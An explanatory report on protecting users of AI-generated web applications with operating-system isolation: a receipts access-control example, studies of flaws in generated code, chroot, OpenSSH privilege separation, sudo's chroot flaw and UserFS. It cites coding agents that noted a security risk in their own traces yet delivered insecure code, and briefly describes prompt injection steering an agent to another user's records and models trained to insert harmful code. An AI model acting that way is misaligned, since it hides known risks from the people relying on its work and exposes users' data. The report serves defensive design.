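# Separating the users of AI-generated software with virtual machines, chroot jails and identity-checked communication

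## Why AI-generated software needs separation, and what the operating system offers

Isolation in computing means keeping one program or person away from data that belongs to another. Operating systems have offered it since people first shared a single machine, usually through user accounts, file permissions, restricted directories and virtual machines. These tools have a new use now that coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run commands, write whole applications from descriptions in plain English. In this practice, popularly called "vibe coding", the person who asked for the application often never reads the code. If nobody has reviewed the code, a mistake in deciding who may see what can expose users' data unless a layer beneath the code, such as the operating system, prevents it.

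### Two settings and three failures

Generated code runs in two settings that call for different precautions. In one, an agent writes a script and immediately runs it on somebody's own computer, for example to sort files or test a repair. The script normally has all the rights of the person using the computer. *SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025) lists 51 things that untrusted code might try in a test environment, including reading environment variables (where programs often keep passwords and access keys), searching the disk from its top directory down, contacting outside servers and taking administrator rights. The paper also reports anecdotally that individual researchers run model-written code directly on personal laptops with few or no protections.

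In the other setting, the agent has finished its work and the application it wrote serves many people, perhaps for years. The risk is then greater for the users, whose records are stored together, than for the machine's owner.

An ordinary bug can do harm in either setting, for example when a script deletes the wrong folder or a page crashes on an odd file name. Code that an attacker has influenced is worse. A language model reads web pages, documents and error reports while it works, and an attacker can plant instructions in them, a technique called prompt injection. Rabin and colleagues also list as a threat models whose developers deliberately trained them to insert harmful code. A package (a ready-made library that the agent downloads from a public collection) may also contain hostile code, which runs with the same rights as the rest of the program.

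A request from one user can also return another user's data, which security engineers call broken access control. A bug usually causes this too, but it needs separate treatment because nothing visibly breaks when the program runs and the page loads with the wrong user's data.

### An expense-claims application with one condition missing

Suppose a company has an agent build an application for expense claims. Ann and Bo upload photographs of their receipts, and each may read only their own. Cy, their manager, may read and approve both employees' claims. A shared service sends mail when Cy approves a claim. The agent builds this in the most common way, with one server process that handles every request and logs in to the database under the same account for every user.

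Ann's receipt has the number 416 and Bo's has 417. To show a receipt, the server runs this query, in which `:id` is the number in the request:

```sql
SELECT image FROM receipts
WHERE id = :id;
```

If Ann's browser sends 417, the query returns Bo's hotel bill. The correct version has one more condition, where `:user` is the person who logged in:

```sql
SELECT image FROM receipts
WHERE id = :id
  AND :user IN (owner, approver);
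```

Ann is neither the owner nor the approver of receipt 417, so the second query returns nothing. Bo and Cy still get the image. *ABSENTIA* (2026), which presents a tool for finding such faults, opens with nearly the same case, in which a page requires a login but then returns an invoice without checking that it belongs to the caller.

The fault easily survives testing, because a test in which Ann opens her own receipt passes. The database can't detect the fault either, because its one account serves every user and must be able to read every row. The operating system can't detect it because all users' requests appear as one process reading one database.

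### How often generated code gets this wrong

*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models write server programs of this kind. It asked 11 models to build 28 small applications, including a login page, a shopping cart and a store for secrets, in each of 14 web frameworks, or 392 tasks in all. Tests checked whether each program worked, and then attacks by security experts were run against it. OpenAI's o1 had the best score for working programs, about 60%. No model scored above 35% for programs that both worked and withstood the attacks, and the attacks succeeded against roughly half of the working programs. These figures combine 13 classes of weakness, only two of which concern access control by name, and the models tested are long out of date.

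Field evidence on access control itself came that spring from applications built with Lovable, a service that generates web applications from a conversation. These applications tend to let the visitor's browser access the database directly, and they rely on row-level security, a set of database rules that determines which callers may read or change each row. The rules serve the same purpose as the condition missing from the receipts query. In *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, Palmer (2025) describes a scan of 1,645 projects from Lovable's public showcase. He and a colleague found inadequate rules in 170 of them, about one in ten, at 303 addresses. The scan covered only homepages, so the true number was probably higher. Palmer worked for Replit, a competitor, which is a reason for some care. The public vulnerability record, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), gives the flaw a severity of 9.3 out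 of 10 and lists it as disputed by the supplier, on the ground that customers accept responsibility for protecting their own applications' data.

The same omission turned up in February 2026. According to a review, *Vibe Coding* (2026), the security firm Wiz found that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had no row-level rules on its database, which exposed 1.5 million access tokens and about 4.75 million records.

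*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) gives a better idea of how common security faults are than single incidents can. It started with 9,041 open-source applications in which AI had written at least 90% of the code. Of these, 984 were web applications live on the internet, and 200 of those were chosen at random. Four AI auditors searched each of the 200, and a fault counted only if two human reviewers both judged it exploitable. The reviewers confirmed 1,186 faults, with at least one in 91% of the applications. The largest class was broken access control, with 339 faults across 64% of the applications. Of those faults, 261 were in server code, where the receipts query is also found. All of the applications came from GitHub and carried traces of Claude Code or Lovable, so software that a company builds and reviews internally may do better.

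Deng and colleagues also investigated what would have prevented the faults. For 70 faults, they restored the project to its state before the fault and had an agent repeat the job three times under each of eight configurations. With a short request and a mid-range model, GPT-5.6 Terra, the fault came back in 25.7% of runs.

| Change from the baseline | Runs in which the fault returned |
|---|---|
| None (GPT-5.6 Terra, short request) | 25.7% |
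| Weaker model (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 39.5% |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 26.2% |
| Request adds that the code must be ready for production | 11.0% |
| Agent has an add-on with security instructions | 11.9% |
| Long request with technical detail | 45.7% |

The last line is unexpected. The researchers concluded from the agents' traces that a detailed specification led the agent to follow the text literally and left less room for its own judgment. These percentages cover every kind of fault, and only faults that an agent had already made once, so they can't be used to estimate how often new code leaks data. They do show that a stronger model does not reliably avoid such faults.

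Two smaller studies also found that instructions matter. Andročec (2026), in *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security*, had one agent build six applications twice, and confirmed 24 faults of all kinds with a list of security requirements and 51 without it. In *Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* (2026), from the compliance company Vanta, three Claude models each wrote a file-upload service that held personal data. Given a plain request, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 both wrote a download page that let anyone download any document, while the newer Opus 5 did not. Adding one sentence saying the data was sensitive and subject to the SOC 2 audit standard removed the fault. Vanta tested only one program per model and request, and added the relevant item to its checklist only after its first list had found nothing.

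The mistakes in AI-generated software seem to have changed between 2025 and 2026. None of the upload services in the Vanta study let a crafted file name reach outside its folder, which used to be the classic error in such code. *SecProbe* (2026) records a GPT-5.6 Sol submission that also secured the file paths but kept an exception for callers with a certain kind of name, so an unregistered caller could read a restricted file. Newer models apparently handle the hazards that all applications share but make mistakes with rules specific to one application. These cases alone would be weak evidence, and Deng and colleagues still found injection faults, a generic error, in 54% of their applications. But research on repair supports the same conclusion. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) gave models 46 real access-control faults to fix. They fixed 37.68% on average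 at the first attempt, and the best commercial agent, Claude Code, reached 78.99%. Inferring the intended policy remained the obstacle. The receipts table, for example, does not show that Cy may read Bo's hotel bill and Ann may not.

### Why the check belongs outside the generated code

A check inside the application has to be present at every point that reads a receipt. In one project that Deng and colleagues examined, the agent had added a key check for a new part of the application but left 11 older entry points without it. Asking the agent to take more care makes this less likely, but in 90 of the 434 runs in which a fault returned, the agent had acknowledged the risk in its own trace and delivered the insecure code anyway. In *Towards an Agent Operating System*, Steinder and Franke (2026) make the general point that the platform must enforce the rules that prompts can only ask an AI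 agent to follow.

Moving a check to a layer beneath the application is not always enough. According to the Vanta study, a cloud provider's configuration rules can block an unencrypted disk or an open network port, but no such rule stops a program from serving a document to the wrong person. In Lovable's case, row-level security was already outside the application code, and it failed because nobody had written adequate rules for it. An outer check helps when someone other than the agent sets it, or when it refuses anything the rules don't explicitly allow.

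It also needs to know who owns which data. *BACGUARD* (2026), a filter that inspects live requests for this fault, states that it depends on ownership information to work effectively. The caller's identity must also come from a trustworthy source. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) analyses services that take a customer's name from the request and then check whether the caller is entitled to that customer's data. This is sound if fixed program code sets the name, but if a language model sets it, hostile text can influence the choice. For example, if Cy asks an agent to summarise Ann's claims and one of her receipts contains a planted instruction, the agent may request Bo's records instead. The check will pass because Cy is entitled to both customers' records.

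### What the operating system checks

The *kernel* is the core of an operating system. It controls memory, files and devices, and ordinary programs can reach these only through requests to the kernel, called *system calls*. A *process* is a running program with its own memory, which other processes cannot normally read. On Linux and other Unix-like systems, every process has a *user ID* (UID), a number the kernel uses to identify the person or service the process runs for. An ordinary process cannot change its UID at will. UID 0 belongs to *root*, the administrator, whom the kernel exempts from most permission checks. A *privileged process* runs as root or has some of root's powers.

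Each file and directory has an owner, a group and a set of *file permissions*, which administrators often write as three digits: one for the owner, one for members of the group and one for everybody else. Each digit is the sum of the permissions granted, with 4 for reading, 2 for writing and 1 for executing a file or passing through a directory. Suppose Bo's receipt is the file `/srv/receipts/bo/417.jpg`. Bo has UID 1002 and owns the file and the directory `bo`. The file and directory belong to the group `approvers`, whose only member is Cy. The directory has permissions 750 and the file 640.

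Now a process with Ann's UID, 1001, tries to open the file. The kernel follows the path from the top. Everyone may pass through `/srv` and `/srv/receipts`. At `bo`, the kernel first checks whether the process has the owner's UID, 1002, and then whether it belongs to the group `approvers`. Neither is true, so the third digit applies. That digit is 0, so the kernel returns "permission denied" before it reaches the file.

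| Process runs for | UID | Digit for `bo` | Digit for the file | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1001 | 0 | not reached | refused |
| Bo | 1002 | 7 | 6 | reads and writes |
| Cy | 1003 | 5 | 4 | reads only |
| Root | 0 | exempt | exempt | reads and writes |

Mistakes in the application's code can't affect this comparison. But the comparison only helps if Ann's requests run in a process with Ann's UID. In the agent's original design, a single process, with UID 1100 for instance, owns every receipt and handles requests from all three people, so the kernel compares 1100 with 1100 every time.

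A *chroot jail* makes all of a process's file paths start from a chosen directory, so Ann's process would have no path to Bo's receipts. *Interprocess communication* (IPC) is any exchange of messages between separate processes, such as the expenses application and the mail service. If the mail service may read every receipt in order to attach it, Ann's process could request receipt 417, and the service would use its own authority to send it to her even though she has no right to read it. Computer scientists call such a program a *confused deputy*, and *Securing the Agent* (2026) describes the same weakness in AI agents that call tools with their own credentials instead of the user's. The first step in preventing this is *identity-aware IPC*, in which the system identifies the caller instead of relying on the name the sender gives.

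A *virtual machine* is a simulated computer with its own kernel. A *hypervisor* is the software that runs virtual machines on a real computer and keeps their memory separate. Ann and Bo could each have their own virtual machine. The *trusted computing base* of any such arrangement is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the separation to hold. *Aegis OS* (2026), a system for running coding agents, defines its trusted computing base as the host's kernel and one supervising program outside the agents' sandbox, and treats the model as untrusted.

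### Three questions for every boundary

OpenSSH, UserFS, jai, Android, Firecracker and Qubes OS each put the boundary in a different place. They can be compared by what each boundary blocks, what it requires, and who can still cross it. The permission check on Bo's directory blocks Ann's process, whatever faults the code in that process has. It requires a separate UID and at least one separate process for each user, whereas the agent's design used one UID and one process for all of them. Root can still cross the boundary, and so can anyone who exploits a fault in the kernel. Any program that runs as Bo can cross it too, because the owner of a directory may change its permissions. A generated script with Bo's UID could therefore open his receipts to every user on the machine.

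## A chroot jail with strict file ownership: OpenSSH

File permissions stop Ann's process when it reaches Bo's directory, while a chroot jail leaves the process with no path to that directory. OpenSSH is a free program for logging in to remote computers and copying files over an encrypted connection. It uses chroot to jail the part of its code that deals with people who have not yet logged in, and administrators can have it jail users after they log in. In both cases the jailed process also runs under an ordinary UID, because chroot alone is a weak boundary.

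### What chroot changes and what stays shared

Every process on a Unix-like system has a root directory, where the kernel starts looking up paths that begin with `/`. (It is unrelated to the root account.) Normally this is the top of the file system, but the `chroot` system call can change it to another directory. Suppose Ann's process has the root directory `/srv/receipts/ann`. If it requests `/files/416.jpg`, the kernel opens `/srv/receipts/ann/files/416.jpg`. If it requests anything under `/srv/receipts/bo`, the lookup fails, because `/srv/receipts/ann` contains no directory named `srv`. Every process that Ann's process starts inherits its root directory.

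*chroot(2)*, the Linux manual page for the call, says that it changes this one ingredient of path lookup "and does nothing else", and that it is not intended as a security measure. The jailed process still shares the kernel with every other process, so it can try to exploit any fault there. It can open network connections, including connections to services on the same machine that trust local callers. It may also learn which other processes are running, although some systems provide that information only through files, which the jail hides.

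Files that were already open stay open too. The kernel checks permissions when a process opens a file, not at each read. A server that opened Bo's receipt and then jailed itself to work for Ann could still read it.

The `chroot` call also leaves the process's working directory (the starting point for paths that don't begin with `/`) unchanged, even if that directory is outside the jail. A jail that was sound at first can also fail later if someone moves a directory out of it while a process is working in that directory, because the process can then reach the rest of the file system from there. Administrators therefore have to make sure that nobody moves directories out of the jail.

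### Why chroot does not hold root

Only a privileged process may call chroot, apart from an exception for user namespaces that matters for UserFS. A process that keeps this privilege can escape the jail. *chroot(2)* describes how root can do so by changing its root directory again. Root can also create device files that give direct access to a disk, and it can take control of processes outside the jail. Chroot doesn't prevent these actions because it changes only path lookup.

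A program that uses chroot for protection therefore has to change its root directory while it still has the root privilege needed to do so, then immediately and permanently switch to an ordinary UID. FreeBSD, another Unix-like system, has a stronger call named `jail()`, but OpenSSH's designers wanted a method that would work on almost any Unix-like system without special kernel support.

### How OpenSSH splits itself in two

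OpenSSH's server originally handled each connection in a process that ran as root from beginning to end. It needed root to check passwords, to sign with the server's private key, to create terminals and to start programs under the user's UID. A programming error anywhere in that process could give root to a stranger on the internet. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, describe how they divided the process into a small privileged part and a larger unprivileged part, a method they call privilege separation. When Ann logs in, it works as follows:

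1. The server starts a process for her connection. This process, the *monitor*, keeps root.
2. The monitor starts a child process and connects to it through a pair of sockets, a private two-way channel.
3. The child changes its root directory to an empty directory in which it may not create files. It then switches to a user ID and a group ID that nothing else uses.
4. The child handles everything that arrives from the network. For any operation that needs privilege, it sends a request to the monitor.
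5. The monitor checks whether it allows that request at this point in the login. If not, it shuts down.
6. Once the monitor has accepted Ann's password or key, the child passes its encryption keys and other working data to the monitor and exits. The monitor starts a new child, which switches to Ann's UID and continues the session.

The monitor accepts very few requests. At first the child can request only the numbers it needs to set up encryption and a signature that proves the server's identity, each only once. It must then have the monitor check a user name before it can submit a password or key. The server's private key never leaves the monitor, which returns only the signature. An attacker who takes over the child can make these requests but gains no access to files.

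After login, the monitor still renews encryption keys and creates terminals. To create a terminal, it opens the device as root, makes Ann the owner and sends the open file through the channel. Chroot leaves open files usable, so a privileged process can give a jailed process a single file without giving it a path to any others.

The expenses application could work the same way. The generated code would run in the child, and a short program that a person had written and checked would act as the monitor. When the child serving Ann needed receipt 416, the monitor would check the owner and pass the child that one open file. If the generated code requested 417, the monitor would refuse. The monitor could match each request to a user because it would have created each channel itself. When neither process started the other, the kernel has to identify the caller, as it does in Android's Binder.

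### What the split achieved and what it cost

Provos and colleagues found that about 68% of the lines of code, including the encryption and compression libraries, ran without privilege and 32% still ran as root. For OpenSSH's own code, the split was 75% to 25%. If errors are spread evenly, two thirds of them can no longer give an attacker root access. The researchers present this as a rough estimate, and the counts are for the program as it was in 2003.

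The five past flaws that the paper examines are better evidence. Each could have given an attacker root, three before login and two after. Privilege separation would have contained all five, including some that nobody knew about when the researchers implemented it. One was in zlib, a compression library from outside the project, so no review of OpenSSH's own code could have found it. Likewise, reviewing a generated application's own code cannot find flaws in the packages it downloads.

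The slowdown was too small to measure reliably. On a 1.13 GHz Pentium III laptop, all four differences were smaller than the spread between repeated measurements:

| Test | One process | Split process | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login, with compression | 0.775 s | 0.777 s | 0.3% |
| Login, without compression | 0.767 s | 0.774 s | 0.9% |
| Sending 10 MB, with compression | 4.229 s | 4.243 s | 0.3% |
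| Sending 10 MB, without compression | 1.989 s | 1.994 s | 0.3% |

The monitor and the child never exchange large amounts of data, which explains the result. An application whose monitor had to copy every receipt would have more overhead, though passing open files would avoid most of the copying. The programming work was moderate. The researchers changed about 950 of 44,000 existing lines and added about 3,000.

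An attacker who controls the child can still connect to other services on the local network and, unless the administrator sets limits, slow the machine by starting processes or long computations. The design also depends on the kernel handling every system call correctly. Because the monitor keeps root, an error in how it reads the child's requests could undo the separation, so Provos and colleagues stress that this interface needs careful review.

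### The ownership rule for users' jails

Code that needs no files can run in an empty directory, but Ann needs her files after she logs in. For this, OpenSSH 4.8 added the `ChrootDirectory` setting, which names the directory to use as the jail after login. The setting is still in the current manual, OpenBSD's *sshd_config*, and is off by default. At the start of each session, the server checks every directory on the path to the jail. Root must own each one, and neither its group nor other users may have permission to write to it.

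A blog post, *openssh 5.1 chrootdirectory permissions issue* (2008), quotes the test from the source code of that time:

```c
if (st.st_uid != 0 || (st.st_mode & 022) != 0)
```

The first half is true if the owner's UID is not 0. The second is true if the directory's permissions include any of the bits in 022, which give write permission to the group and to everybody else. If either half is true, the server ends the session. A directory owned by root passes with permissions 755 but fails with 775, because its group could write to it.

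Suppose the company lets its employees send in receipts by SFTP, OpenSSH's file-transfer service. Until now Bo has owned `/srv/receipts/bo`, so OpenSSH would refuse to use it as a jail. The administrator has to transfer that directory to root and give Bo a subdirectory. SUSE, which publishes a version of Linux, confirms in its instructions that ordinary users may own and write to directories inside the jail. The new tree looks like this:

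```
PATH                             OWNER  GROUP      MODE
/                                root   root       755
/srv                             root   root       755
/srv/receipts                    root   root       755   Cy's jail
/srv/receipts/ann                root   root       755   Ann's jail
/srv/receipts/ann/files          ann    approvers  750
/srv/receipts/ann/files/416.jpg  ann    approvers  640
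/srv/receipts/bo                 root   root       755   Bo's jail
/srv/receipts/bo/files           bo     approvers  750
/srv/receipts/bo/files/417.jpg   bo     approvers  640
```

These settings put Ann and Bo in their jails, with `%u` standing for the name of the person logging in:

```
Subsystem sftp internal-sftp

Match User ann,bo
    ChrootDirectory /srv/receipts/%u
    ForceCommand internal-sftp
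    DisableForwarding yes
```

Cy has a similar block with `/srv/receipts` as the jail, so he sees both employees' directories and can read their files as a member of `approvers`. Ann's session gets these results:

| Ann's process tries to | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| read `/files/416.jpg` | allowed | Ann owns the file |
| read `/srv/receipts/bo/files/417.jpg` | no such file | the path starts inside her jail |
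| create a file in `/` | permission denied | root owns the directory, and others may not write to it |
| rename or delete `/files` | permission denied | this requires writing to `/` |
| reach `417.jpg` through a directory outside the jail that was left open | permission denied | Bo's `files` directory gives other users no access |

The last line shows why the jail also needs separate UIDs. An open directory can be a way around chroot, but the kernel still checks Ann's UID against the permissions on Bo's directory.

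The setting `internal-sftp` makes OpenSSH use the file-transfer code built into the server, so the jail needs no programs or other support files, and no generated code runs in the session. An interactive session would need at least a shell and some basic device files inside the jail. Chroot restricts Ann's access to files but not to the network. By default, OpenSSH lets users relay connections through the server, so she could still reach internal services. `DisableForwarding` turns off this relaying. According to the manual, this helps only if the user has no shell, and Ann has none.

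The server checks ownership only when a session starts. OpenBSD's manual therefore tells administrators to prevent other processes, especially those outside the jail, from changing the directory tree. It also warns that OpenSSH cannot detect every unsafe arrangement. A root maintenance script that moves Ann's old claims to an archive could create the kind of opening described in *chroot(2)*.

### When a privileged program relies on a user's files

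Ann may not write to the top of her own jail because programs look for their settings at fixed paths, many of them in `/etc`. Anyone who can write to the top of a jail can create an `etc` directory there and decide what those settings are. This does little harm if the program that reads them runs as Ann, but it is dangerous if the program runs as root. The rule looks excessive at first, and administrators have often complained about it.

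Red Hat, which also publishes a version of Linux, relaxed the rule so that users could own their jail directories and use their home directories as jails. But some program files carry a *setuid* mark, which makes the program run with the rights of the file's owner, often root, no matter who starts it. According to Red Hat's bug report, such a program could run inside the jail, read settings the user had written and give that user greater privileges. The attack worked only if the user also had access to the machine from outside the jail and the program was on the same file system as the user's home directory. Ubuntu's *CVE-2009-2904* (2009) records the flaw as specific to Red Hat's modification, and Red Hat issued corrected versions.

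The following year an administrator asked on OpenSSH's mailing list how someone who could only transfer files could run a program. The OpenSSH developer Damien Miller (2010), in *Directory permissions in chroot SFTP*, gave three possible ways: a misconfigured server, a bug in the server's unprivileged code, or a bug in the file-transfer program. The ownership rule limits the damage if any of these happens. It requires users to keep their files one directory further down, but Miller pointed out that a session can start there automatically.

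The same kind of mistake caused a serious flaw in sudo, a program that lets approved users run commands as root. One option let users run a command with a root directory of their choice, if sudo's rules allowed it. From version 1.9.14, which SecurityWeek dates to 2023, sudo switched to the chosen directory while it was still checking whether the user had permission. Sudo's maintainer, Todd Miller (2025), explains in *CVE-2025-32463* that an attacker could place a configuration file in that directory to make sudo load the attacker's code, which then ran as root. The attacker didn't need to be on sudo's list of approved users.

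MITRE's *CVE-2025-32463*, the public record of the flaw, rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10. On 29 September 2025 CISA (2025), the US government's cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its catalogue of those that attackers are known to exploit. Version 1.9.17p1 of sudo reversed the change and deprecated the option, meaning the developers advise against using it and plan to remove it. The maintainer considered the option error-prone and thought few people used it.

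Here chroot did harm because the untrusted user had built the directory tree and a privileged program entered it. In OpenSSH, by contrast, root builds the tree and the process inside has only the user's rights. The flaw also matters outside any jail. A hostile generated script running under Ann's UID on a machine with a vulnerable version of sudo could have become root and read Bo's receipts.

### Judge: an unprivileged UID for generated programs

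Some systems that run generated code also start as root, set up restrictions and then give up root. *Klear-CodeTest* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them, a sandbox called Judge from the Chinese technology company Kuaishou. The team built Judge to compile and run code for programming-contest problems, and used it while creating tests for 27,965 of them. A language model wrote some of the programs Judge ran, which produced test inputs.

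Before it runs a program, Judge switches from root to UID 1536, and it stops if the switch fails. It ends the program if the program makes a system call that is not on an approved list. The list has 78 calls for C and C++ and 312 for Python, whose interpreter needs more. This makes Judge less reliant than OpenSSH's 2003 design on the kernel handling every call safely, though the difference is much smaller for Python. Judge also removes all network access, a restriction Provos and colleagues had left to outside tools, and limits processor time, memory and file sizes.

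Judge gives the program a private view of the file system in which everything except its working directory is read-only. The paper's description of Judge does not include chroot, and the program can still see the machine's ordinary directories. Fu and colleagues write that this view also isolates the program from other users' data, but making a directory read-only does not prevent the program from reading it. Keeping that data secret depends on file permissions that deny access to UID 1536 and on the system-call list.

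Fu and colleagues compared Judge with Firejail, a commonly used Linux sandbox. On 8,234 problems with Python solutions, Judge took 902 seconds and accepted 7,058 solutions, while Firejail took 1,006 seconds and accepted 6,851. With 100 test cases per problem, Judge took 45% less time than Firejail. The tests measured speed and how often correct programs ran properly, but did not include attempts to break out.

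A single UID is enough for Judge because contest programs hold nobody's private records, but it could not keep Ann's scripts apart from Bo's.

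## A user ID for every visitor to a website: UserFS

OpenSSH can switch to Ann's UID when she logs in because its monitor runs as root. A web application normally runs without root, which is sensible, especially if nobody has reviewed its code. But it handles everyone's requests under a single UID, so the kernel cannot distinguish Ann's requests from Bo's. *Making Linux Protection Mechanisms Egalitarian with UserFS* (Kim and Zeldovich, 2010) addresses this problem with UserFS, an addition to the Linux kernel that lets programs create UIDs, call chroot and set network rules without being root.

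### User IDs as files

UserFS represents each user ID as a file, called a *Ufile*, in a special directory tree under `/userfs`. A process that has a Ufile open may run as that UID. Suppose a setup program for the expenses application runs as UID 1100 and needs an identity for Ann, who has no account on the web server:

1. The program opens its own Ufile, `/userfs/1100/ctl`. Every process may open the Ufile for its current UID.
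2. Through this open file, it requests a new UID. UserFS creates one, say 5001, with the Ufile `/userfs/1100/5001/ctl`. (Real numbers would be above one billion.)
3. UserFS makes UID 1100 the owner of the new Ufile and gives it permissions 600, so other ordinary users cannot open it. The owner can change these permissions as for any file.
4. A process that has opened the Ufile can switch to UID 5001. The kernel then treats it like any other process with that UID.
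5. The process can also delegate this right. It passes on its *file descriptor*, the number by which a process refers to a file it has opened, much as OpenSSH's monitor passes an open terminal to its child. The receiver can then switch to 5001, even if the permissions would have stopped it from opening the Ufile itself.

With delegation, a small login program can check Ann's password and return her Ufile to the process that handles her request. That process can then act as Ann but not as any other user, and neither program needs root privileges.

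The directories also show who created each UID, so an administrator can trace a process with UID 5001 back to UID 1100. Deleting a UID deletes every UID created beneath it and stops their processes.

Linux has a limited supply of UIDs, so UserFS has to reuse them. It gives each UID a generation number, which changes when someone deletes the UID, and rejects open Ufiles from an earlier generation. Ordinary files have no generation number, so if Ann leaves the company and a new employee receives her UID, 5001, that employee can read any receipts she left behind. Kim and Zeldovich left this problem to the application because a full solution would have slowed the system or required large changes to the kernel.

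### Which setuid programs to trust in a jail

UserFS lets any user build a jail, so it cannot rely on OpenSSH's ownership rule to protect setuid programs from files that the user wrote. After a user calls chroot, UserFS honours the setuid bit only on programs owned by that user's descendants, which are the UIDs that the user created directly or through other UIDs.

The setuid program `su` switches to another account after checking that account's password. UID 1100 could, for example, build a jail with a false password file and a copy of `su` that belongs to root. Root is not a descendant of 1100, so `su` runs without root's rights and the false file is useless. A setuid program belonging to UID 5001, which 1100 created, would still work, but 1100 could already act as 5001. When root itself calls chroot, every user counts as a descendant and setuid programs work as usual.

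UserFS also guards against escapes from the jail. The process must already have the new root directory as its working directory, and it may not have any directory open. It also cannot later receive an open directory from a process outside the jail. The researchers believed these checks were sufficient but had no formal proof.

A chroot jail doesn't restrict network access, so UserFS attaches network rules to UIDs. Only a UID's parent may change its rules, and a process's traffic must satisfy the rules of its own UID and every UID above it. A process therefore cannot escape a restriction by creating a new UID.

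### How the wiki handled a request

Kim and Zeldovich tested the design on DokuWiki, a wiki program written in PHP that keeps its pages as files and restricts who may read or edit some of them. PHP code normally enforces these restrictions. The modified version gave each wiki user a UID and set the permissions on the page files to match these restrictions. Where several users needed access, it used *access control lists* (ACLs), which hold permissions for named users in addition to the usual three digits.

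A request to edit a page went through these steps:

1. The web server started a new PHP process. The first line of the wiki's code created a temporary UID, with no rights to protected pages, and switched to it.
2. The process read the user's name and password from a cookie in the request.
3. It started `dokusu`, a 160-line program that ran under the wiki administrator's UID, and sent it the name and password.
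4. `dokusu` compared them with a password file that only the administrator could read. If they matched, it opened the user's Ufile and passed the descriptor back.
5. The PHP process switched to the user's UID and tried to write the page.
6. The kernel checked the permissions on the page file. In the paper's example, a user called Alice could write to one page but not to another that she was only allowed to read.

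The kernel made the decision in step 6 even if the PHP code lacked its own check. The experiment kept the password in a cookie for convenience, but Kim and Zeldovich note that `dokusu` could accept temporary session numbers instead.

### The bugs it stopped and the cost

The researchers looked up six reported flaws that had let attackers compromise DokuWiki, and added UserFS to an older version that contained all six. It stopped attacks on five of them. Of those five, three let an attacker insert code, one let a crafted path reach outside the intended folder, and one was a missing permission check, as in the receipts query. The faulty code still ran, but only with a temporary UID or the UID of one wiki user.

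The sixth flaw was *cross-site request forgery*, in which another website makes a logged-in user's browser send a request that the user never intended. The request carries the user's real login details, so the process gets that user's UID and the kernel does not block it. Six flaws in one program are a small sample, but they were real flaws, and they included the type that matters most for Ann and Bo.

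The changes to existing programs were small:

| Program | What UserFS made possible | Code added or changed |
|---|---|---|
| DokuWiki | a UID for each wiki user | about 80 lines, plus 160 for `dokusu` |
| FTP file server | logging users in without running as root | 50 lines |
| `su` and a new command, `ualloc` | running a program under a fresh UID | about 300 lines |
| `ssh-agent`, which holds login keys | hiding the keys from the user's other programs | 2 lines |
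| Chromium browser | drawing each window's pages in an empty jail without network access | one function call replaced |

These programs also relied on new libraries of about 2,100 lines and on the kernel module, which had just under 3,000 lines. A mistake in the module could undo the separation for every program on the machine.

On a 2.8 GHz Core i7 computer, creating a UID took 0.022 milliseconds. Fetching a wiki page took 61 milliseconds instead of 45, or 36% longer, mostly because each request had to start `dokusu`. The researchers expected that using a login program that stayed running would reduce the extra time considerably, but they did not measure one.

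### The expenses application under UserFS

For the expenses application, the setup program would create UIDs 5001 for Ann, 5002 for Bo and 5003 for Cy. The receipts must be stored as files, as in the previous section's directory tree. Bo owns `/srv/receipts/bo/files`, and an ACL entry lets Cy read it. The entry replaces the group `approvers`, because the UserFS prototype does not create groups.

Cy's approvals need a directory of their own. If they were in Bo's `files` directory, Bo could delete an approval record and write another, because he may change anything in that directory. Cy therefore owns `/srv/receipts/bo/approvals`, which Bo may only read. The setup program's UID owns the directory above both. The kernel then gives these results:

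| Request from | UID | Receipt 416 (Ann's) | Receipt 417 (Bo's) | Approval of 417 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody logged in | temporary | refused | refused | refused |
| Ann | 5001 | reads and writes | refused | refused |
| Bo | 5002 | refused | reads and writes | reads only |
| Cy | 5003 | reads only | reads only | reads and writes |

Even if the generated code forgets every check, it cannot let Bo approve his own hotel bill.

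DokuWiki's PHP code received every user's password. Hostile generated code with the same access could keep Bo's password and use it during a request from Ann. A short, human-reviewed program should instead handle the login, remove the login details from the request, switch to the user's UID, and only then start the generated code. Kim and Zeldovich mention a related design in which the web server, not the PHP code, switches to the temporary UID.

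Separate UIDs protect better against mistakes than against code that is malicious from the start. The same code serves all three people, so while running as Bo it could copy his receipt to a shared temporary directory, then read it there when handling a later request from Ann. Blocking network traffic and running the code in a jail without shared directories would close the obvious routes. But code running as Cy could still leak the receipt, because it can read Bo's receipt and write approval records that Ann can read.

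### When the receipts are in a database

Suppose the application still keeps its images in a database, and the process serving Ann switches correctly to UID 5001. The process then logs in to the database under the shared account and sends the faulty receipts query. The database is a separate process with its own UID, which owns the database files, so the kernel lets it read them and Ann receives Bo's hotel bill as before.

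Kim and Zeldovich acknowledged that UserFS protects files, processes and devices but not individual database rows, which they left to future work. This gap is serious for an ordinary web application, whose most sensitive records are usually in the database. Hostile code can also do more than exploit a forgotten condition, because every process needs the shared database password. Code running as Ann can therefore send any query the application's account allows.

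One remedy is to give each user a separate database account and store its password in a file that only that user's UID can read. The kernel then prevents users from reading each other's passwords, and row-level rules in the database determine which rows each account can see. Someone still has to write those rules correctly, which did not happen in the Lovable applications.

### User namespaces in standard Linux

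Kim and Zeldovich built UserFS as a module for Linux 2.6.31. The standard kernel has since gained *user namespaces*, which provide similar powers in a different way. A user namespace is a set of processes with its own numbering of user IDs. Ordinary processes have been able to create user namespaces since Linux 3.8, according to the Linux manual page *user_namespaces(7)*.

A map translates between the numbers inside and outside. Suppose a program running under Ann's ordinary account, UID 1001, creates a namespace with this map:

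```
0  1001  1
```

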